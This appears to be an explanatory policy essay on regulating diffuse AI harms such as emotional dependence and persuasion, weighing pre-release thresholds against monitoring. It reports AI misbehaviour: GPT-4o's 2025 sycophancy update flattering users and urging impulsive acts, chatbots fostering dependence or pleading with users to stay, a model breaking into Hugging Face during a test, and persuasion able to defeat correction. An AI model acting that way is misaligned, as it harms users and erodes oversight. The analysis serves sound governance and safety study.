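# Adaptive monitoring and regulation as alternatives to pre-deployment thresholds for diffuse AI harms

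## What diffuse AI harms are and the two ways to regulate them

A *diffuse harm* is small or uncertain for each person, but builds up over time and becomes serious because it affects many people. Users of artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots may come to depend on them emotionally, lose skills they no longer practise, or gradually change their opinions. A student loses almost nothing by having a chatbot draft one essay, but if most students in a country do this for ten years, the loss may be large, and nobody will be able to say when it happened.

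Governments have two broad ways to deal with harm from a new AI system. They can demand evidence before release and refuse approval if the evidence is bad, or they can allow release, monitor use, and make the developer change or withdraw the system when something goes wrong. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that prominent discussions of AI safety focus on vivid catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, and risk overlooking harms that accumulate through everyday use. They warn in particular that an assessor who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample of a model's outputs cannot conclude from that sample that the model is safe for months of use.

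### A weapon and an emotional dependence

Making a pathogen for use as a weapon takes several steps, and an attempt fails if any step fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each of three steps and a 1% chance of completing a fourth. If the steps are independent, the attempt succeeds about once in 800 tries. A model that raises the chance of completing the hard step from 1% to 50% raises the chance of success to one in 16. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain only doubles the chance of success, to one in 400. The hard step is a *bottleneck*, which is a difficult step on the way to a harm where testers can check whether an AI model removes the difficulty. Growing a virus in a usable form might be one.

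Testers know what they are looking for and can test for it before release. They ask people without specialist training to attempt the hard step, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare the results. The findings depend little on how popular the model later becomes, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm. The test can still miss dangers because, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, combining a system with other tools can extend its capabilities in unpredictable ways.

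Emotional dependence has no such step. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and offer more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other. Li and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not claim that it is common. It shows why a test of single replies would find nothing, because removing any one reply would probably not change the outcome.

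The total harm is then a sum over groups of users, where each group contributes its number of people times the chance that their pattern of use ends in dependence. That chance varies with how lonely a person is, how many hours a day they talk to the chatbot, and for how many months. A developer who knew everything about the model would still not know the total, because it depends as much on people and their habits as on the model.

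Even the direction of the effect may differ from person to person. Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. They also cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after use. Their position paper draws on social media for mechanisms to investigate in chatbots, but it does not measure how much harm chatbots do.

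It does explain well why such harm is hard to see. An investigator can inspect the text of a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. Cause is also hard to assign. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. Measuring the change requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, and people can reasonably disagree about all three. These difficulties are not evidence for or against the existence of the harm.

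### A small rise among 10 million users

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 10 million users, and 1.0% of them, or 100,000 people, suffer some harm each year, such as a dependence serious enough to disturb work or family life. The developer releases a new version and the rate rises to 1.1%, or 110,000 people, so the new version adds 10,000 cases a year.

Each user's added risk is one in 1,000. A doctor who sees eleven patients dependent on the new version can expect that ten of them would have become dependent on the old version too, but cannot tell which one would not have. A small trial would not help much either. In a one-year trial with 1,000 users of each version, the expected counts are 10 cases on the old version and 11 on the new, and chance alone often produces larger differences. Such a trial has very little *statistical power*, which is the probability that a study detects an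 effect of a given size if the effect is real.

The average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. If all 10,000 extra cases occurred among 200,000 adolescents, the risk in that group would have risen by five percentage points, far more than the average of one in 1,000. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems that accounts for users' ages, recommends separate baselines for this reason. Longer sessions, for example, may be healthy engagement in adults but a sign of dependency in adolescents.

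The number of cases should be read alongside a measure of use. If the invented chatbot had grown to 20 million users while the rate fell to 0.8%, cases would have risen to 160,000 even though each user was safer than before. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates total harm from harm per use. In its case study of conversational AI and self-harm, total harm appeared to be growing, but use was growing faster, so harm per use seemed to be falling. This result depends on estimates of use, and a regulator would want firmer figures before relying on it.

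### Approval before release

Approval relies on a *pre-deployment threshold*, a level of measured capability at which a developer may not release a model without specified safeguards. A rule might hold back any model that enables novices to grow a dangerous virus until the developer has installed filters against such requests. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published criteria for deciding which risks it tracks in a comparable way. A threshold requires that somebody understands in advance how the harm comes about, that a test measures the right step in that process, that the level is agreed, and that some body has the power to refuse release. A weapon whose development has a bottleneck can meet all four conditions. Emotional dependence meets at most the last, because no known level of capability separates the chatbots that cause it from those that do not.

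Testers can get somewhat closer with a *propensity test*, which measures how often a model behaves in a given way rather than whether it can, usually before release. For example, they might send the model 1,000 messages written as if by lonely users and count the replies that discourage them from meeting friends. A bad score is a good reason to hold the model back, but a good score is evidence only about the replies, not about how months of use would affect people.

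There is still a serious case for acting early. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, collects the arguments for preferring rules that apply before harm occurs to lawsuits that follow it. Plaintiffs will struggle to prove what an opaque system did to them, and harms may be latent or hard to observe and measure. A rule can also change a system's design for everybody, whereas a court usually compensates one person. These arguments favour regulation over litigation more clearly than they favour approval over correction, because a regulator who monitors released systems and can order changes to them avoids several of the same problems. Kaminski's reservations about risk regulation apply to both designs. It typically rests on the assumption that people will adopt the technology, works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and rarely compensates injured people in full.

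### Correction after release

Correction depends on *post-deployment monitoring*, the systematic collection of evidence on how people use a released system and what effects it has. One example is a quarterly survey that asks the same users how long they talk to a chatbot and how often they see friends. Stein and colleagues distinguish information about where businesses build models into their products, about how people use those products, and about incidents and wider effects on society. They want governments to link these kinds of information, because policymakers can learn little about AI from a rise in loneliness until they can compare it with figures on use.

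The design needs institutions that can act on evidence as well as collect it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) says institutions must be able to observe deployed systems, detect harms, preserve evidence, notify those concerned, and alter or withdraw a system. Detecting a harm achieves little if the regulator cannot order a change. European law already contains duties of this kind, such as monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, but according to the same paper, researchers have rarely examined whether these duties take effect when a deployed system does harm.

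Other industries offer some encouragement. Stein and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population and can add warnings or remove a product from the market. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths by investigating accidents, though only in high-income countries. Diffuse harms can be harder to notice. A crash is obvious, and a doctor may connect a rash with a new pill, but a person who has slowly withdrawn from friends may see nothing to report. For harms too diffuse or private for reporting, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends population surveys and data from AI providers.

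*Adaptive regulation* uses rules that regulators plan to revise as evidence arrives, through a procedure set in advance. For example, a regulator might require companion chatbots to suggest a break after two hours, and commit to reviewing that interval every year against survey results. Under a related duty in the EU's Digital Services Act, the biggest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the law's term for certain kinds of large-scale risk, such as damage to users' mental well-being.

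Regulators can also limit how many people use a new system while little is known about it. In a *staged rollout*, a developer releases a system to growing shares of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then all of them, and someone decides at each stage whether to continue. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a firm tests a product with a limited group under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. For example, a health regulator might let a company try a counselling chatbot on 500 patients and suspend a licensing requirement during the trial.

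### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology David Collingridge, is a classic statement of the tension between acting early and acting late. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. In the early stages, they can change the technology but do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

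*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too.

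Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and favoured decisions that are easy to correct. People can discover the mistakes in such decisions quickly and cheaply, and the mistakes do little lasting damage. He also advised keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on any one of them. Correction after release builds on this advice.

Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost of monitoring when it matters. In 1908, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes because no one knew it would be necessary. Deciding what to monitor already requires some prediction. The objection is sound, but it applies less to chatbots than to early cars. Croy himself notes that the electric car of 1990 was new but far more predictable than the car of 1908. Chatbots similarly follow long experience with social media, so people already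 suspect emotional dependence and have some idea how to ask about it.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the risk. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often coped well when a new technology caused harm by a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They also coped with nuclear power and aviation, where a limited number of competent operators could build precaution into equipment and routines. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with loosely defined technologies, which Parson says include AI.

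Under this scheme, a pathogen made with a model's help is a new technology acting through a fairly familiar mechanism, so a test can anticipate it. Emotional dependence is closer to one of Parson's hard cases, the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents, because it appears only after people have changed their habits. For hard cases, he recommends controls that authorities can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. He also recommends being ready to intervene early, and to control too much, where waiting could cause serious harm. The dilemma is therefore a reason to make rules adjustable, but it does not settle how much a government should allow before it has the evidence.

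### Three objections to relying on correction

Some harm cannot be undone. Withdrawing a chatbot does not give back the years that an adolescent spent talking mostly to it. Harm to a society can also be hard to reverse. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) warns that market dominance and institutional routine may set a course that small later adjustments cannot change. Paz supports revisable rules, arguing that firms adapt to fixed risk categories and push harm elsewhere, so this concern comes from a supporter of adaptive regulation as well as from its critics.

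People may also notice the harm too late. *Detection lag* is the time between when a harm starts and when someone establishes that it is happening. With the hypothetical chatbot, an 18-month lag would mean 15,000 extra cases before anyone begins to discuss a remedy. Meanwhile, users and businesses would come to rely on the new version.

Evidence alone does not oblige a regulator to act. Even with an excellent survey, a regulator can put off a decision by commissioning another. The European Environment Agency, in its advice on applying the precautionary principle, warns of such "paralysis by analysis" and urges action once there are reasonable grounds for concern. A *trigger* is meant to prevent this delay. It is a finding, defined in advance, that obliges a named body to take a named step. For the invented chatbot, the rule might be that if two successive surveys put the yearly rate at 1.05%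 or more, the national regulator must halt the rollout within 30 days. But surveys of only a few thousand respondents could not reliably tell 1.05% from 1.0%, so whether the regulator had to act would depend largely on chance.

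## Deciding whether a harm needs a threshold before release

Anyone who wants to use both approval before release and correction afterward needs a rule for deciding which harms each should handle. Some AI developers have written such rules for their own models, and these rules leave most diffuse harms out of the tests that can delay a release.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could let models improve themselves. OpenAI promises not to release a model that has reached a threshold until safeguards have made the risk small enough.

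OpenAI adds a capability to this group only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from the model to the severe harm. It must be *measurable*, meaning that testers can build an evaluation whose results closely track the potential for that harm. It must be *severe* in the sense just given. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure could put it right.

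A model that helps novices grow a dangerous virus meets all five. The path to an epidemic is clear, testers can have novices attempt the hard step, thousands could die, a novice with a search engine would probably have failed in 2021, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

A risk can fail to meet a criterion for a threshold and still be very large. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because outsiders cannot fully study their development without classified information. It lists them among its "Research Categories", for which it promises to work on better tests.

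The last criterion uses "or", so it excludes only harm that is both slow and repairable. OpenAI applied it generously to self-improving AI, which it tracks because the risk is "potentially irremediable", even though it calls the consequences hard to predict. The criterion doesn't specify who must show that a remedy exists or how good the remedy must be. These gaps hardly matter for a virus, but they may decide whether emotional dependence qualifies, because a developer can always point to some remedy, such as a reminder to take a break.

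### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's December 2023 framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a category for persuasion. The category's highest level, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, had considered the category one of the framework's strengths. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and did not make persuasion a research category either.

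OpenAI's two reasons were that many of the challenges need solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which criterion they fail. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists, as replacements for the category, the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline is accurate about the framework, but OpenAI had not called the risk harmless.

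The need for a response from society is a weak reason to drop a test for persuasion. Pandemics also need a response from society, and OpenAI still tests for biological risk. Its plan for the most dangerous biological capabilities combines a halt to development with support for better public policy and pandemic preparedness. The measures OpenAI cites for persuasion also address only part of the problem. It supports technical standards and state laws that help people find out where content came from. This information can expose a forged video, but it does little for a user who already knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds its arguments convincing.

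The argument from OpenAI's criteria is stronger, but it depends on how OpenAI defines severe harm. The definition covers deaths, grave injuries and large financial losses. If a chatbot changed the result of an election without causing any of these, the harm would not count as severe, however many voters it had misled. Persuasion could therefore fail to meet the criteria only because the definition leaves out political harm.

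The change also affects what the public learns. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish evaluations in each category it tracks, but it no longer makes that promise for persuasion. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, which models may not achieve. OpenAI revised it in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

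Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a further rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026. The company had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. Neither event concerned persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated the model under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, mentions work on a framework for the safety arguments that should precede training. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the five criteria of 2025 are probably still in use.

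### Meta's version of the rule

OpenAI took the criteria partly from Meta, whose Frontier AI Framework dates from February 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Meta was the first to propose that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable.

Meta's revised and renamed document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the criterion. It has four criteria where OpenAI has five: a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is not a separate criterion, but Meta calls a risk plausible only if it can define a scenario that testers can simulate, which has much the same effect. Meta acknowledges that a catastrophic harm may fail these criteria, for example because it unfolds gradually or people can partly remedy it, and assigns such harms to "other safety and integrity processes". Whether that protects anyone depends on whether the people who run those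 processes can delay a release.

Large-scale fraud, one of the outcomes on Meta's list, shows that a harm can affect many people and still suit a threshold. It includes scams in which a criminal spends weeks winning a victim's trust. Any one victim's loss may be small beside the total, and the criminal works largely by persuasion. But Meta can say who would use the model and what steps they would take: finding victims, writing to them, running false accounts and moving the money. It also describes the "manual bottlenecks" that limit how much scam centres can now steal. A tester can check whether a model removes those bottlenecks, but emotional dependence has no such step to check.

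### The argument for monitoring

The case for keeping diffuse harms out of thresholds can be set out in five premises and a conclusion.

1. A threshold is useful only if a test before release can measure something that closely tracks the harm.
2. No such test exists for diffuse harms, because they depend on who uses a system, how, and for how long.
3. Diffuse harms build up slowly enough for someone to detect them while most of the damage is still to come.
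4. Once someone has detected the harm, the developer can change the system and the people affected will largely recover.
5. Somebody with the power to require the change will use it.
6. Therefore, monitoring and adjustable rules protect people from diffuse harms better than a threshold does.

The claim about what makes a threshold useful is right, since a bad test can hold back a harmless model or certify a harmful one as safe. But the lack of a good test does not show that a developer should release the model to everyone. That conclusion follows only if general release is the default, which a cautious regulator might not accept. For example, a government could keep companion chatbots away from children until a long trial had finished, without measuring any capability.

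Some tests for these harms can be run before release. Researchers can ask people for their opinions, let them talk to a model about politics, and ask again afterwards. This measures the effect of one conversation on the people in the study, not the effect of a year of conversations on a country, but a very large effect in the laboratory would be a good reason to worry. Propensity tests can likewise catch a model that often urges lonely users to avoid their friends. The claim that no test exists is therefore about half true for persuasion and somewhat more true for emotional dependence.

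Slow harm also gives less warning than it seems to. Suppose that dependence takes a year to develop, and that the invented chatbot's new version reaches all 10 million users in its first month. The first cases will not appear until 11 months after everyone has started using it. By contrast, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, as Constantin reports. A program can detect an attempted hack from what the model is doing, but it cannot detect from a conversation that the user has stopped seeing friends.

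How well a harm can be repaired depends on the harm itself and on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user overnight, but it cannot change copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Some harms are also easier to recover from than others. A user can quickly correct a false belief about a tax rule, while an adolescent cannot recover lost years.

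The weakest premise is that someone will act. Inaction is more harmful under monitoring, because people keep using the model until someone intervenes. A slow or timid regulator therefore does much more damage than it would under a threshold, where the model stays unreleased until someone approves its safeguards. That protection depends on the developer respecting the threshold, and OpenAI's leadership, for example, can reject the advice of its own safety group.

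The argument gives good reasons to distrust thresholds for most diffuse harms, but it supports relying on monitoring only if somebody has arranged for early detection, a workable remedy and a duty to act. OpenAI and Meta have shown that these harms do not fit their frameworks, but they have not shown that another process will deal with them, which is harder.

### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz agrees that if people can muddle through a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out, but he objects that persuasion may not remain a harm of that kind. People whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect, and they may talk others out of trying. He also thinks that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, and he worries that under its approach OpenAI will in practice put off dealing with each danger as not yet serious enough until it is too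 late.

People whom an AI system has not persuaded can still correct it. If a chatbot nudges its users towards one party, then non-users, journalists, rival companies and the other party can notice. A regulator can compare users with non-users and order a change even if the users would oppose it. Societies have regulated advertisers despite their skill at persuasion, which suggests they could also regulate a chatbot that is about as persuasive as a skilled advertiser.

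This reply works for ordinary persuasion but not for the extreme kind in OpenAI's old framework. A model that could convince almost anyone could also convince regulators, who use chatbots too. As a precedent, Meta counts losing the ability to monitor an AI system as an outcome to prevent, without waiting to see what further harm would follow. Persuasion strong enough to stop people from correcting a model would be a similar loss, so it also warrants a threshold.

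A developer has to measure its models to know how close they are to that level. OpenAI says that it continues to study how persuasive its models are and revises its categories when it learns something significant. That narrows the disagreement, but the public still has no stated level at which OpenAI would act. OpenAI could easily have compromised by making persuasion a research category. It would then have committed to developing tests and sharing summaries of the findings where feasible, without having to delay any release.

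### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", its term for a level at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings.

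The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must judge whether the risk is acceptable before they put such a model on the market.

OpenAI now works under both approaches. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation as a key risk. When it announced the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore assesses manipulation under the first framework but not the second. This shows that persuasion is specific enough for a developer to assess before release, but not that the assessments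 are any good. A manipulation test that looks for deliberate misuse could easily miss a chatbot that shifts opinions without anyone intending it.

### Sorting four harms

All four harms below are plausible in OpenAI's sense, because somebody can describe how an AI system would cause them. The table applies the other criteria and separates ordinary persuasion from extreme persuasion. The judgements are rough, and new evidence could change several of them.

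| Harm | Can a test before release track it? | Could it be severe by OpenAI's definition? | Is it net new? | Is it immediate or beyond repair? | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | Partly, through experiments | Only if deaths or large losses follow | Probably, at this cost and scale | Usually neither | Monitoring, with extra limits before elections |
| Persuasion that works on almost anyone | Yes, in principle | Yes | Yes | Possibly beyond repair | Threshold |
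| Emotional dependence | Only the model's replies | Yes, with enough users | Partly | Partly beyond repair for the young | Monitoring, with early limits for minors |
| Loss of skills | Hardly at all | Possibly | Partly | Hard to repair once teaching stops | Regular tests of people |
| Job displacement | Partly | Yes, through lost income | Perhaps, at this scale | Usually neither | Employment and social policy |

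Ordinary persuasion is harder to leave to monitoring near an election, because correcting a chatbot afterwards would not reverse the result. Suppose that all 10 million users of the invented chatbot vote in the same national election, and that it leads one in 1,000 of them to switch from one party to its rival. Those 10,000 switches would move the margin by 20,000 votes, since each takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other. That would not change the outcome of most national elections, but it could decide a very close one. A regulator could leave persuasion to monitoring for most of the year and still forbid major changes to a chatbot in the last weeks of a campaign.

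For emotional dependence, severity depends heavily on the number of users. The invented chatbot's new version adds 10,000 cases a year. If one case in 50 ends in a grave injury such as a suicide attempt, 200 people would be injured, well short of thousands. With 500 million users and the same rates, 10,000 people would be injured. A threshold based only on capabilities would treat the two cases alike, because the model's capabilities are the same in both. A regulator would do better to tie its demands to the number of users, and to act earlier for children, whose lost time is the hardest part of the harm to repair.

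Detecting a loss of skills requires testing people. Each year, a hospital can ask its radiologists to read a set of scans without the AI system, then compare the scores with those from earlier years. Testing the model cannot replace this, because a more accurate model may well cause more loss of skill by giving doctors less reason to check its work. An individual can usually retrain if somebody still knows how to teach. But a profession that stops training beginners for 15 years may run short of teachers, which would make its loss of skill very hard to reverse. Employers and licensing bodies are better placed than AI developers to watch for such losses.

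Job displacement can reach OpenAI's figure for severe damage. If five million people each lose $40,000 a year in wages, the total is $200 billion, although gains elsewhere may offset some of it. Testers can also gather useful evidence before release by giving a model the tasks that make up a job. But there is no suitable safeguard. A filter can block requests about viruses and leave the model's other uses intact, but a filter that stopped a model from doing accountants' work would remove what customers are paying for. Governments can respond with income support, retraining or taxes, and test results would give them time to prepare, but no single score would be a good reason to block the release.

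## Dividing the work between tests before release and monitoring after it

How often a model behaves badly is one cause of a diffuse harm, and a developer can measure it before release even where a capability threshold does not fit. To combine tests with monitoring, a regulator has to know which part of a harm each can measure.

### Five factors

A simple formula separates the parts. The total harm *H* that a chatbot does to its users in a year is

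*H* = *N* × *E* × *r* × *p* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of users, and *E* is the exposure per user, such as the number of conversations a year in which a user seeks emotional support. The rate *r* is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot behaves harmfully, *p* is the chance that a conversation with such behavior harms the user, and *D* is how long the harm lasts.

Suppose the invented chatbot's 10 million users each have 50 such conversations a year, and it behaves harmfully in 2% of them. If one harmful conversation in 100 leads to a case of dependence, that makes 10 million harmful conversations and 100,000 cases a year. If each case lasts six months, those cases add up to 50,000 person-years of dependence. A new version that behaves harmfully in 2.2% of the conversations, with everything else unchanged, would cause 110,000 cases a year.

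A propensity test estimates *r* if the testers choose realistic conversations. The developer can count *N* and can estimate *E* from how people used the previous version. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request such data, including what people use an application for, such as therapy. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These signs do not establish that the chatbot caused the dependence.

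*p* and *D* can be measured only once people use the system, because they depend on who those people are. *The Watchtower Imperative* lists traits that affect *p*, including how well a user understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and how likely it is to replace human company. Adolescents find it harder to stop than adults do. A developer can look for signs that users have trouble stopping in session lengths and how soon they return, but it can learn how long a harm lasts only by following the same people for months.

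Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that a tenth of the invented chatbot's users have 200 supportive conversations a year and a 4% chance of harm from each bad conversation, while the rest have about 33 conversations and a 0.67% chance. The averages are still 50 conversations and 1%, but the total rises to about 200,000 cases because the people with the most exposure are also the most vulnerable. The regulator therefore has to apply the formula to each group separately.

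Feedback between users and the product is a bigger problem because the factors are no longer independent. A chatbot that flatters people may attract more use, so *E* rises along with *r*. If both rise by 10%, the hypothetical chatbot causes 121,000 cases instead of 110,000. Users who withdraw from their friends may become easier to harm, which raises *p*. If the developer trains the next version on users' approval, *r* may rise again. A test of a fixed model before release misses these changes because it holds the factors constant.

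### A procedure for one harm

For emotional dependence, a regulator and a developer could divide the work in five steps.

1. Name the behaviour precisely enough that two graders would usually agree on it. An example is a reply that presents the chatbot as a substitute for friends or family.
2. Measure its rate before release. Programs that play lonely users could hold 100,000 conversations with each version, which is enough to tell a rate of 2.2% from one of 2.0%.
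3. Set a limit on the rate. A regulator who will accept no more than *C* cases a year can set it at *C* / (*N* × *E* × *p*). For the invented chatbot, 100,000 cases allow a rate of 2%, so the new version would fail.
4. Name the outcome to watch afterwards. A survey could ask the same users every six months how much time they spend with friends and whether they have tried and failed to cut down on the chatbot.
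5. Use the outcome to correct the test. If *p* turns out to be 2% rather than 1%, the limit falls to 1%. If many dependent users describe a chatbot that pleaded with them to stay, the testers add pleading to the behaviours they count.

The limit in the third step falls as the number of users grows. The hard part is estimating *p* before the first survey.

Simulated conversations cost much less than human volunteers, so testers can run enough of them to detect small changes that a trial of people would miss. But a precise estimate is useful only if testers measure the right behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. Its pre-release evaluations had not included a specific test for sycophancy.

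### The sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

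Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive the new version while the others keep the old one, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable test results and released the update.

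The problem probably came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the ratings that helped produce the behaviour resembled the evidence that persuaded the company to release the model. In terms of the formula, the A/B tests measured whether people liked the product, which gives some indication of future *E*, but nobody measured *r*.

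Monitoring worked quickly. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a good result for correction after release, but the case was easy because flattery is visible in single replies and OpenAI could act without finding out whether anybody had been harmed. A similar rise in dependence would have taken much longer to notice.

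OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which moved some of the work from monitoring to tests, as the fifth step of the procedure requires. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception and personality, even when the evidence comes from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI would still decide for itself how large a problem must be to be unacceptable.

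### Tests of emotional reliance and mental-health conversations

OpenAI has since published scores for two related behaviours in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The emotional reliance test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the mental health test as covering conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. Both tests deliberately use hard cases on which earlier models did badly, so their failure rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

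OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows how quickly the scores can change. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant gave acceptable replies in 25.1% of the mental health cases and 68.8% of the emotional reliance cases. The October version scored 94.4% and 98.6%. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, fell to 88.3% and 94.5%.

More recent tests simulate whole conversations. A program plays a difficult user, adapting to each of the model's replies, and graders assess every reply, not just the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for models released on 6 August, compares two new models with the one they replaced. The table gives the share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

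| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI calls Sol largely comparable to its predecessor, apart from a statistically significant decline in performance on self-harm. Yet the share of bad messages on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. A difference of that size can fail to reach significance if the test is small, so a regulator should not read "no significant difference" as "no difference". If a limit had been set beforehand, OpenAI would have had to say whether 3.9% was acceptable.

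The company released the models partly because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments with real users. It promised to investigate the disagreement. A similar one had appeared in November 2025, when GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline emotional reliance test but better in live use, with high statistical confidence. The offline conversations are long and close to the worst case, whereas live measurements cover the ordinary mix of conversations. Bad replies are so rare in that mix that small A/B tests usually give OpenAI only a rough estimate of how often they occur. A model could therefore improve for most users while getting worse for the few most at risk.

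A newer method, *deployment simulation*, is meant to combine the advantages of tests before release and monitoring after it. It takes real conversations with the current model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement, which an automated grader scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used this method to predict that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, which would still be 200,000 in every billion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in an earlier trial, the method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

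The invented chatbot's rate rises by a factor of only 1.1, whereas simulated and real rates for the older model in the July card typically differed by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI compares one simulation with another, which removes some of this error, but a rise this small would still be hard to detect with confidence. The simulations also replace only the last reply, so they leave out any effect that the new model has on the user over the following weeks.

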